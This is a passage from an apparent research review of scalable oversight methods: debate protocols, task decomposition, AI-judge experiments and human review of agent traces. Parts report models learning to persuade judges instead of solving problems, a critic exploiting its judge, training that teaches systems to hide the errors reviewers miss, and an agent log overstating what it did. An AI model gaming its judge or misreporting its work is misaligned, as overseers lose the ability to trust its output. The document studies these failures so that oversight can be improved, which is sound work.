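At the bottom of the tree, a human judges one small claim, and the score depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the human's verdict. Each round is worth more points than the last, so an estimator that keeps lying loses its earlier gains when the human gives a verdict.

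In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor the prover is hiding, while saying that one of them certainly does. The prover then has to find a range where 10% is badly wrong, which it can't do unless it knows where the factor is. It will probably pick a range with no factor, where the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick, the next error is about one percentage point. Not knowing where the factor is therefore hurts the prover, whereas in ordinary debate it hurt the opponent.

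The estimator can also defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about every sub-claim, so the honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the prover claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

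Under the weakest-link rule, stability gets worse as the number of steps grows. If every step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of ten is wrong can be as high as 1%, so ρ is 10. For 1,024 steps, ρ is 1,024.

Dividing the steps into small groups makes each level more stable, but the guarantee weakens with each added level. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a score of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels. With groups of four steps and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this margin, or they can affect the score more than the right answer does. The bound on the estimator's effort grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which is a factor of about 17 million. For a plan in which every one of 1,024 steps must be right, reading all the steps would take far less work. Brown-Cohen and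 colleagues expect the method to save work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims in a group.

The proof also assumes that the prover knows the answer to every sub-claim it might have to defend. If it does, and has a stable argument, it can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort, even when the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore fails in the safer direction, by rejecting some correct arguments. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

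### Can people divide problems well enough?

All these protocols need a human or an AI to divide hard problems into pieces that a person with limited time can handle. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at this and that anyone who has worked at a company has seen the evidence. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant, but it drew detailed replies.

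For centuries, businesses have had strong financial reasons to divide work well. Even so, Wentworth argued, a business owner who knows contract law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because the owner doesn't know what the law allows and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. The same goes for a product designer who can write code. Wentworth also cited an experiment in which people made little progress on a problem when each worked on it for a few minutes and then passed it to the next person.

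Large trees could also have a problem even if everyone in them is honest. People near the top choose which answers to pass on, and they tend to pick claims that sound urgent or persuasive over ones that sound dull, whether or not they are true. With enough people producing answers, the ones that reach the top may be the most persuasive in the whole tree.

An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described ten-person teams whose members constantly had to explain their work to one another. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and only someone who understood both would see it. In the engineer's view, replacing ten such people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

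Other researchers thought companies were a poor guide. Wei Dai pointed out that economists explain many of the inefficiencies of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, whereas copies of one AI model could all have the same goal. Rohin Shah added that designers could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it for every copy, while a company has to teach its procedures to each employee. A hundred rounds of amplification, with every question split into two sub-questions, would also approximate a tree of 2<sup>100</sup> agents, which might be able to use strategies that no company could.

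Wentworth accepted the argument about reusable procedures but thought people should test it on humans first. He found the other two arguments less convincing. He had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal, and bureaucracies don't generally improve as they grow. He claimed that people can't divide problems in general, though he didn't deny that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well. He also claimed that a safety strategy built on division could fail because of one sub-problem that nobody knows how to split.

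Much of this dispute is about doing work rather than checking it. *AGISF Week 4* argues that decomposition could help people verify an AI's output even if it can't solve every problem. This seems right for local errors. An owner who couldn't draft a contract can still check that the price and the dates are correct. Wentworth's objection is more serious for cross-part errors, where checking a plan may require the same combined knowledge as writing it. The clinic's manager knows that she needs a week to be sure of the new software, and the technician knows which disk the backup is on. Neither will object to step 4.2 until one of them learns what the other knows.

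### When every piece is right and the total is wrong

Some conclusions depend on adding up evidence rather than on a chain of steps. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research into whether the next AI system is safe to use. People would have to combine many separate findings into one estimate of the risk. The researchers argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no individual finding is.

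Suppose ten papers each give a reason to think the new system is safe, each has a 10% chance of being mistaken, and the system is dangerous only if all ten are. If the mistakes are independent, the risk is one in ten billion. But if all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory is false and all ten are mistaken, the risk is at least 5%. Each paper's 10% estimate can still be right, so a reviewer who checks the papers one by one will find nothing to correct.

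Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to be common. Copies of an AI agent share their training, human reviewers share biases, and papers in one field share methods. Comparing papers two at a time can't reveal some of these connections. Similarly, if two fair coins are tossed, how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match are unrelated when compared in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third.

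Most oversight protocols combine verdicts by simple logic, which cannot handle connected uncertainties. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since the estimator states how the sub-claims in a group depend on one another. But the bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for a group of *q* sub-claims. The factor is about 4,000 for a group of four and about a billion for a group of ten, the number of papers in the example.

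Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which, a technique from engineering safety cases. They also propose giving people less to combine by having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then testing whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. Asking an agent to select the most important papers would also reduce the number of papers, but people would have to trust its selection.

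Their other main concern is training for human approval. If people reward work that looks right to them, the system learns to avoid the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they overlook. For example, an agent might make 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle. If its reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, they catch 55 in all. If the agent makes only 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones after training, the same reviewers catch 17 of the 50.

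In this example, training has reduced the number of errors that get through from 45 to 33. But reviewers who found 17 errors and still believed they catch 55% would conclude that about 14 had escaped, less than half the true number. They would need to keep measuring their detection rate by planting errors as subtle as the real ones.

Bowkis and colleagues make a theoretical argument and don't claim to know how large these effects would be. They grant that decomposition is still useful if people judge the pieces more accurately than they would judge the whole. In most fields, later experience would gradually expose the remaining errors. They worry most about safety assessments, because people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

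### Debates with AI judges

Several teams tested debate in 2026 with AI models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming problems or visual logic puzzles and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the strong model argued for its answer unopposed. In the debate condition, a critic also read the answer and said whether it agreed.

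The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which averages how well the judge identified correct answers and how well it identified incorrect ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
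| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate works if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. A later version of the research, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairings are too few to tell which description is right.

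Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique would also take much less work than a full debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate instead of only testing it. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The model solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model from the same family judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it was learning to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. Adding a critic that received more reward whenever the model received less largely prevented this.

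At its best, the model trained through debate solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the model trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the small gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

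The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. The limit protects the judge from manipulation by restricting what the judge can learn, which is the trade-off Saunders described. In another team's similar experiment, solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve before training.

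Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without a critic by making the model write its solution in short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect the format interfered with the model's mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about whether short steps make a solution easier to check.

In both studies, the judge could read the whole solution, and the critic drew its attention to particular places. The judge never had to reach a verdict on a long plan from one small piece of it. The experiments therefore support using an opponent to decide where a reviewer looks, but they don't test following a tree of claims down to a single claim. Human judges might also respond differently, since they don't share the debaters' training and would tire.

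In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that an AI agent's attempt at one long task can run to millions of words and symbols, far too many for people to judge quickly. They expect people in this kind of training to write the rules of the debate, audit some of the results and revise the rules, while AI judges handle the individual cases. The researchers in the mathematics experiment could audit the judge against known answers, but auditors of open-ended work would have to decide for themselves whether the judge was right.

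## What happened when people judged work that had been split into pieces?

The AI judges in the debate experiments could read a whole solution. Very few experiments have tested how well people judge one piece of work without seeing the rest. Ought, the non-profit that studied factored cognition, ran the most direct of these. Its judges saw a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps.

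### One step of an argument

Ought published the experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. A staff member read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. This expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and in either case used quotations to argue for it. A second expert picked other quotations to rebut the argument.

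Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw the quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert divided the claim into sub-claims. Some judges saw one sub-claim with its quotations, and others saw the main claim with its sub-claims and had to assume the sub-claims were true. The average depth-2 argument had about four steps.

At least four people judged each step, and each estimated the probability that the claim they saw was true. A step passed if a chosen one of the judges' answers, such as the median or the lowest, was high enough. Ought then combined the steps by the weakest-link rule. The researchers chose which answer to use and how high it had to be after collecting all 2,722 judgements, so as to accept the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

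| Version | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 0.55 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Depth 1 | 0.65 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Depth 2 | 0.69 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The main analysis covers 49 arguments, but the first two rows include two more. Judges could have scored 0.51 by rejecting every claim, so these scores are less impressive than they look. At depth 2, the judges rejected more than half of the true claims, although only one of the eleven claims they accepted was false. They gave one more correct verdict at depth 2 than at depth 1, and Ought concluded that the experiment doesn't show whether the extra level helped. With only 49 arguments, chance could have moved the score of 0.69 by about 0.13 in either direction.

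Other settings gave worse results at depth 2:

| Answer used for each step | Must be above | Correct verdicts | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 0.67 | 90% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.59 | 60% |
| Median | 75% | 0.55 | 60% |

The settings that produced the score of 0.69 also used a value close to the judges' lowest answer, so one very sceptical judge could cause an argument to be rejected. This suited these judges, who tended to believe what they read. Their average answer was above 50% on most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. But a rule based on the lowest answer becomes stricter as judges are added, so a larger panel would need different settings.

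### Evidence that was missing

To find out why judges accepted false claims, Ought examined nine that passed under the middle rule in the table above. (The precision and recall Ought reports for that rule imply that eight passed.) In eight of the nine, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence.

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. They leave out whether the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular, though together they sound convincing. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut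 an argument only with quotations, which could not show that something was missing.

A judge could just as easily accept that the clinic can return to its old system for a week, since the plan includes steps for making, testing and restoring a backup. People who saw a shortened fault tree also failed to allow for what was missing, even though, unlike the judge, they had a line for "all other problems" to remind them.

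In other cases, a quotation supported the claim when read alone, but the rest of the review showed that the claim was false. One expert claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists and quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who saw only those words could reasonably think the activists were teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, which is clear from details scattered through the review, such as the fact that one of them is a college graduate. A rebuttal could contain only 200 characters, while a review might have 5,000.

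In these cases, according to Ought, the claim is more than 60% likely to be true given only the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review as well. A judge who sees only the quotation and answers 60% has therefore made no mistake with the evidence she has. She needs someone to give her the missing context, and neither training nor more judges would help much.

One way to do so is to rewrite each piece so that a reader can understand it without the original document. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes this as a standard step in fact-checking, done after researchers divide a sentence into small claims. For example, "rich kids" might become "adults from rich families who behave like children". But whoever rewrites the quotation has to realise that age will matter to the judge.

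Dividing the arguments also led judges to reject sound ones. Under the same middle rule, they rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of those rejections. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a few quotations. One review has a paragraph on the small cruelties that a film's heroine endures, including a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence in it could be quoted to show that.

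The experiment has several weaknesses. The person who wrote each claim also built the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgements from people who said they already knew too much. More importantly, no group of ordinary participants read the whole review before judging, so we can't tell how much of the inaccuracy came from splitting the arguments and how much from the difficulty of the claims.

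### Ten minutes each

People who are allowed to see all of the work may still not have time to read it. In late 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes each, then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. Wentworth cited this experiment as evidence that people are bad at dividing problems.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four of them in 48 hours of work. A programmer working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for each problem. The result is weaker evidence against the relay because 15 of the problems never got more than five players, or at most 50 minutes of work, and most of the players were new to the game. The organisers thought the relay was probably less efficient than working alone but had not compared the two rigorously.

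The longest relay is the most relevant to reviewers. Forty-one people worked on one problem in turn, and one wrong line of code was still there at the end. Later players could have read that line in the shared program, but ten minutes was barely enough time to learn what the program was supposed to do.

One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, but finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code. Dividing up the work of checking a solution may therefore be much harder than dividing up the work of solving the problem.

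Better preparation makes programming far more productive when the work is split into pieces. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers build parts of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone in the usual way. The others worked in teams of seven on tasks that took a few minutes. Each task consisted of one function and a description of everything a developer needed to know about it.

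Developers with these small tasks made their first contribution after 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone. A team of seven produced 5.76 times as much as one developer, although each member was about 1.3 times less productive than someone working alone. Four reviewers found no significant difference in code quality, which they judged by clarity, simplicity and consistency. Aghayi and LaToza did not count the work of designing the system before dividing it. The players in the relay had to do that design work themselves, ten minutes at a time.

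### Summaries of summaries

In the largest project in which people judged divided work, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). People took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, which was too long to do each time the model needed feedback. GPT-3 could also process only about 1,500 words at once.

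A program therefore cut each book into about 200 short passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, the model summarised each group, and the process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. A typical book needed four levels of summary. At every level, people either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two it had written, and training made the model more likely to write the kind of summary they preferred.

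The people who compared summaries saw the book only at the bottom level. At higher levels, they saw the summaries from the level below, with some earlier ones for context, and had instructions to judge the new summary only against that material. If a summary of chapter three contained a mistake, a summary of the first ten chapters that faithfully repeated it would count as accurate.

Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Given only the passage, the model wrote that the character had been asked for "her hand in marriage". A reader of the passage might notice that the phrase was ambiguous, but a reader one level up, who has only the model's summary, would think it was a proposal.

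The researchers tested the finished system on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but on average they were clearly better.

People also scored the summaries of whole books significantly lower than the summaries at any single level, which they had judged against the text each one directly summarized. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the final summary contains the errors from every level. As a rough illustration, if each summary kept 90% of what mattered in the text below it, every reviewer would see a loss of 10%, but after four levels the final summary would keep only about 66% of what mattered in the book.

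Chapter summaries can leave out something important without anyone making an error. In a mystery, a detail in an early chapter may seem trivial until the last chapter. Love or resentment may build up through dozens of small incidents, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. One version of the model was trained only to imitate human summaries. Its highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir suddenly introduces a woman called Laura, who has breast cancer, and then moves on to policy in the Middle East.

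Poor work at the lower levels also made the upper levels harder to judge. When people found the input summaries less coherent, they agreed less often about which new summary was better. This may be one reason training on the upper levels brought no improvement. The last large model the researchers trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before, and they could neither explain the decline nor rule out a programming error.

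These results don't show that judging whole books would have worked worse or better than judging pieces. The researchers estimated that in the time needed to make 100,000 judgements of pieces, people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books. They thought it was probably infeasible to train the model on whole books by simple methods, so they had no whole-book system to compare theirs with.

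Wu and colleagues regretted not letting people consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, which might have stopped some errors from passing into later summaries. This would have complicated the software, and the models of the time could read too little at once to benefit. Models can now read a whole novel, but many systems still summarise very long documents in stages. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) warn that repeated merging can amplify false statements. They found that Llama 3.1 models wrote better summaries when they also received relevant parts of the source. Human reviewers would probably benefit too, though this experiment did not test them.

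### A program split for the person repairing it

People did much better when they could see every piece. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked programmers to repair faulty solutions that GPT-4, then a leading model, had written for contest problems. Some programmers received the original solution, and others received one that GPT-4 had divided into named functions, each with a short description of what it did. The 30 participants, 11 of them experts, worked for 177 hours in total.

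Non-experts fully repaired 9 of the 30 programs when they were undivided and 19 after the model had divided them. For experts, the figure rose from 17 to 27. Non-experts working on divided programs thus did slightly better than experts working on undivided ones. Dividing the programs also cut the time non-experts needed to get them passing 68% of the tests from 40 minutes to 12, and made experts 2.4 times as fast. The display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had made people faster but not noticeably more accurate, whereas dividing the programs improved both speed and accuracy.

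Most of the benefit came on problems that had taken non-experts more than 40 minutes, and there was hardly any on problems that had taken less than 25. This fits the idea that hierarchy helps only when there is enough detail to hide, but part of the difference may come from how the problems were sorted. A problem could count as hard because the person who got it was having a bad day, and the next person would probably have been faster with or without help.

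For comparison, Wen and colleagues also divided the programs using a fixed rule that turned every loop and every "if" statement into its own function. This produced the most pieces, and the simplest by a standard measure of complexity, but did not effectively help people repair the code. In the successful method, the researchers gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse divisions before it made new ones. These examples came from earlier repairs, in which programmers worked on the same solutions divided in different ways. The researchers recorded how quickly each version improved and what the programmers said had helped or hindered them.

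Three programmers could not tell in advance which division would help. They looked at two versions without repairing them and voted for the more useful one, and they were right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing examples of past repairs. A company might therefore choose badly if it picks a layout for its agents' plans by asking reviewers which one they like.

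Two of the examples show how a good division can expose omissions and errors that span several parts. One program had separate functions for changing a set of doors and for changing a single door. Programmers could tell from this structure that the solution treated each door independently, although the doors in the problem affected one another. Another program had functions for two special cases involving piles of objects, and people who saw them side by side noticed that a third case was missing.

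But the participants had advantages that a reviewer of a plan usually lacks. They knew that every program was faulty, because the researchers had removed the correct ones. They could also run the code and submit it for scoring as often as they liked, so a conflict between two functions would show up as a failed test even if they had not thought to compare them. The clinic could get some of this benefit by rehearsing a failure on day five before approving the plan. Wen and colleagues also did not test programs with subtle, misleading errors that people tend to overlook.

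The researchers also ran each divided program on the test cases and rejected it if its results differed from those of the original. Without this check, people might have reviewed a program that GPT-4 had changed while rearranging it. Such a check would be useful in any review, but an agent's plan in ordinary language has no equally simple test.

### Newer tests with stronger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat these experiments with current models. The closest is *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for people who can't read code. The system translates an AI-written program into structured English, which the user can read as an overview or in detail. A language model highlights lines that may not match the user's request and generates a question about each.

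Before building it, the researchers studied 394 errors made by two recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. A reader could recognise 325 of them from the English description, and 86% to 91% of those were visible from the faulty line and a few lines around it. If this is typical, roughly seven in ten errors are local, and a reviewer who sees only the small piece containing one has enough information to find it.

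It is probably too optimistic for long plans. The errors came from separate programming exercises, and the two programmers who classified them could see the test results and error messages. They were deciding whether a known error was visible, which is easier than finding an unknown one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which reviews research on larger projects, divides problems differently. Reviewers can often spot an unclear name or missing documentation from the changed lines alone, but they must understand the whole change to find code that does the wrong thing.

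Many of the errors in the exercises were also reasonable guesses about something the user had not specified, such as leaving out records the user wanted to keep. A reviewer who sees the faulty line can't recognise it as an error without knowing the purpose of the whole program.

With the new system, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. Yuan and colleagues combined the layered description with highlighting, automatic repair and formal checks, so the improvement doesn't show how much the layers contributed.

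Other recent studies vary the help people receive while judging, rather than how much of the work they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), participants rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences one at a time, some with an AI fact-check. In one study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), everyone read an AI's argument for an answer, and some also received questions to research before judging it. Those questions resemble the sub-questions of factored cognition, except that the AI wrote them.

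*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that would test the problem of missing context more directly. Developers will review changes made by an AI agent. Some will see only the changed code, while others will also see either the original request, a short explanation or the full record of the agent's work. The researchers will count how many defects the developers find and how many false alarms they raise, and will record whether they accept the right changes.

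### What did the successful reviewers have?

The programmers who repaired divided code could open every function and test the whole program. Ought's judges and most of the people who compared book summaries could not check the rest of the work. This is the most obvious explanation for the difference in results, and it fits the mistakes people made. They could have learned from the film review that the activists were adults, and from the chapter that the request was for a dance.

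Access to the whole program was not always enough. The code reviewers studied by di Biase and colleagues also had it, but they found no more errors when the change was split in two than when it was left whole. They did not know whether the code contained errors. The programmers repairing contest solutions knew that theirs did, and they got a new score after each attempt, so they had a strong reason to keep looking in other pieces while errors remained.

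The quality of the split mattered as well. Even with full access and a known fault, people got little help from functions cut out by a fixed rule. Wu and colleagues also divided the books by a fixed rule, based mainly on length. They suggested that a model might learn to divide them better, but doubted that this would help with a theme spread thinly over a whole novel.

Comparing such different tasks can't show how much each of these factors matters. Even within one experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, where all 36 participants supervised coding agents, the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants who rated themselves better at the programming language did better, while experience with AI agents made no significant difference. The difference between judging film reviews and judging contest programs could easily affect success rates as much, whatever the judges were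 allowed to see.

A fairer test would give all reviewers the same plan, divided the same way, without telling them whether it was faulty. One group would see a single box, another could open every box, and a third would read the flat plan. Nobody yet knows whether a manager who can open every box would notice the clinic's missing backup more often than one who reads all sixteen steps in a row.

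## Do nested views of an AI agent's work help people find its errors?

Many AI agents already give their users something like the clinic's boxes. They show a trace, a record of the agent's plan, its actions and its reasons for them, and some let the user open each step of the plan to see the actions inside. In 2025 and 2026 several teams studied people reviewing such plans and traces. None of them compared nested and flat versions of the same trace with nothing else changed, so their results can't settle whether nesting helps. The results do show which errors people miss with various displays, and how sure people feel when they miss them.

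### Collapsible steps and a family trip to the aquarium

The first of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser for its user. Its trace is a hierarchy, with the task at the top, the plan's steps below it and the individual actions below those. A user can read every action, or collapse a step and read a short summary of it. Clicking an icon next to an action opens a screenshot of what the agent saw.

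Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once, so that they would have to leave the agent alone and come back to it. The table excludes attempts that timed out or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

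In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total.

These were local errors, so the effort of combining distant parts of the trace can't explain why people missed them. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. One participant did notice that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

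The counts measure how well a person and an agent did together, and the agent caused some of the failures. Two participants learned that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, but when they asked for the residents' rate, the agent failed to get it. The study shows that people can miss a lot with collapsible steps, but because everyone used the same display, they might have missed as much or more in a flat log.

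### A flowchart, a paragraph and a checklist

Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of condensing it. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answers were right.

- The flowchart showed the main actions in order, with a frame around actions that the agent had repeated, such as looking up reviews for each of six hikes.
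- The citation view was a paragraph justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification view listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For a question about museum membership, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

| View | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
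|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

The flowchart showed the process most clearly, and people using it found errors least often. In this study, people often defended wrong answers by pointing to a reasonable process. The clinic's four box titles might reassure a reviewer in the same way, because backing up, converting, switching over and retiring the old system is a sensible order.

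This comparison is only suggestive, because each view had its own three tasks and the flowchart's may have been harder. People also spent the most time with the specification view and consulted the original trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation view. They may have found more errors with the specification view because the checklist led them back to the details.

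Participants liked the specification view best on average and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the full trace came first. People may dislike reading the details even when they believe they need them.

### Thirteen errors out of 24, twice

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues placed requirements and assumptions alongside the full trace and linked them to it. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the action and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

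The researchers reported effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences as a number of standard deviations, so that effects on time and confidence ratings can be compared. People who recognised a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. Dividing this 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.66. Hedges' *g* includes a correction for the small sample, which reduces the figure to 0.65, and it has a minus sign because the time fell.

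By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the times follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen success with the new display would be faster than one with the old display about two times in three. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with successes being far faster, no faster or slightly slower with the new display.

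For accuracy, *g* was only 0.18. The article gives percentages and averages that readers can use to calculate how many judgements of each kind people made.

| Judgement | Ordinary display | New display | Confidence, ordinary (1–7) | Confidence, new (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a wrong answer | 13 | 13 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 11 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 24 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
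| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | – |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, though they may have found errors faster with the new one. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people raised two fewer false alarms.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05), so a manager could have rechecked the approvals that her reviewers felt least sure about. With the new display, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so low confidence no longer identified the bad approvals. The rise in confidence for missed errors was large (*g* = 0.85), but its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and a bigger study might find a much smaller effect.

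The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers made the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. A reader who relied on the checklist would have accepted the agent's mistake, just as a reader in the experiment with novels accepted a false report of a marriage proposal from the chapter summaries.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. People who review agents' work all day are unlikely to redo it, so the choice of display might matter more in an office than it did in this study.

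### A graph with a missing arrow

A graph of the steps produced a better result in a September 2026 study, *From Review to Reuse*. Wu, Wang and colleagues built a program that turns a finished trace into a graph. Its boxes are the agent's steps, and its arrows show which steps use the results of others. Clicking a box shows that step's inputs, settings and outputs.

Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly. In every session they had a chat window with the request, a progress checklist and the results, and in some they also had the graph. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The difference was statistically significant after allowing for the task and the person. They also understood the process better with the graph, answering 82% of questions about it correctly, compared with 57% without.

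| What went wrong | Right verdicts, chat only | Right verdicts, with graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request mixed up where two groups of articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
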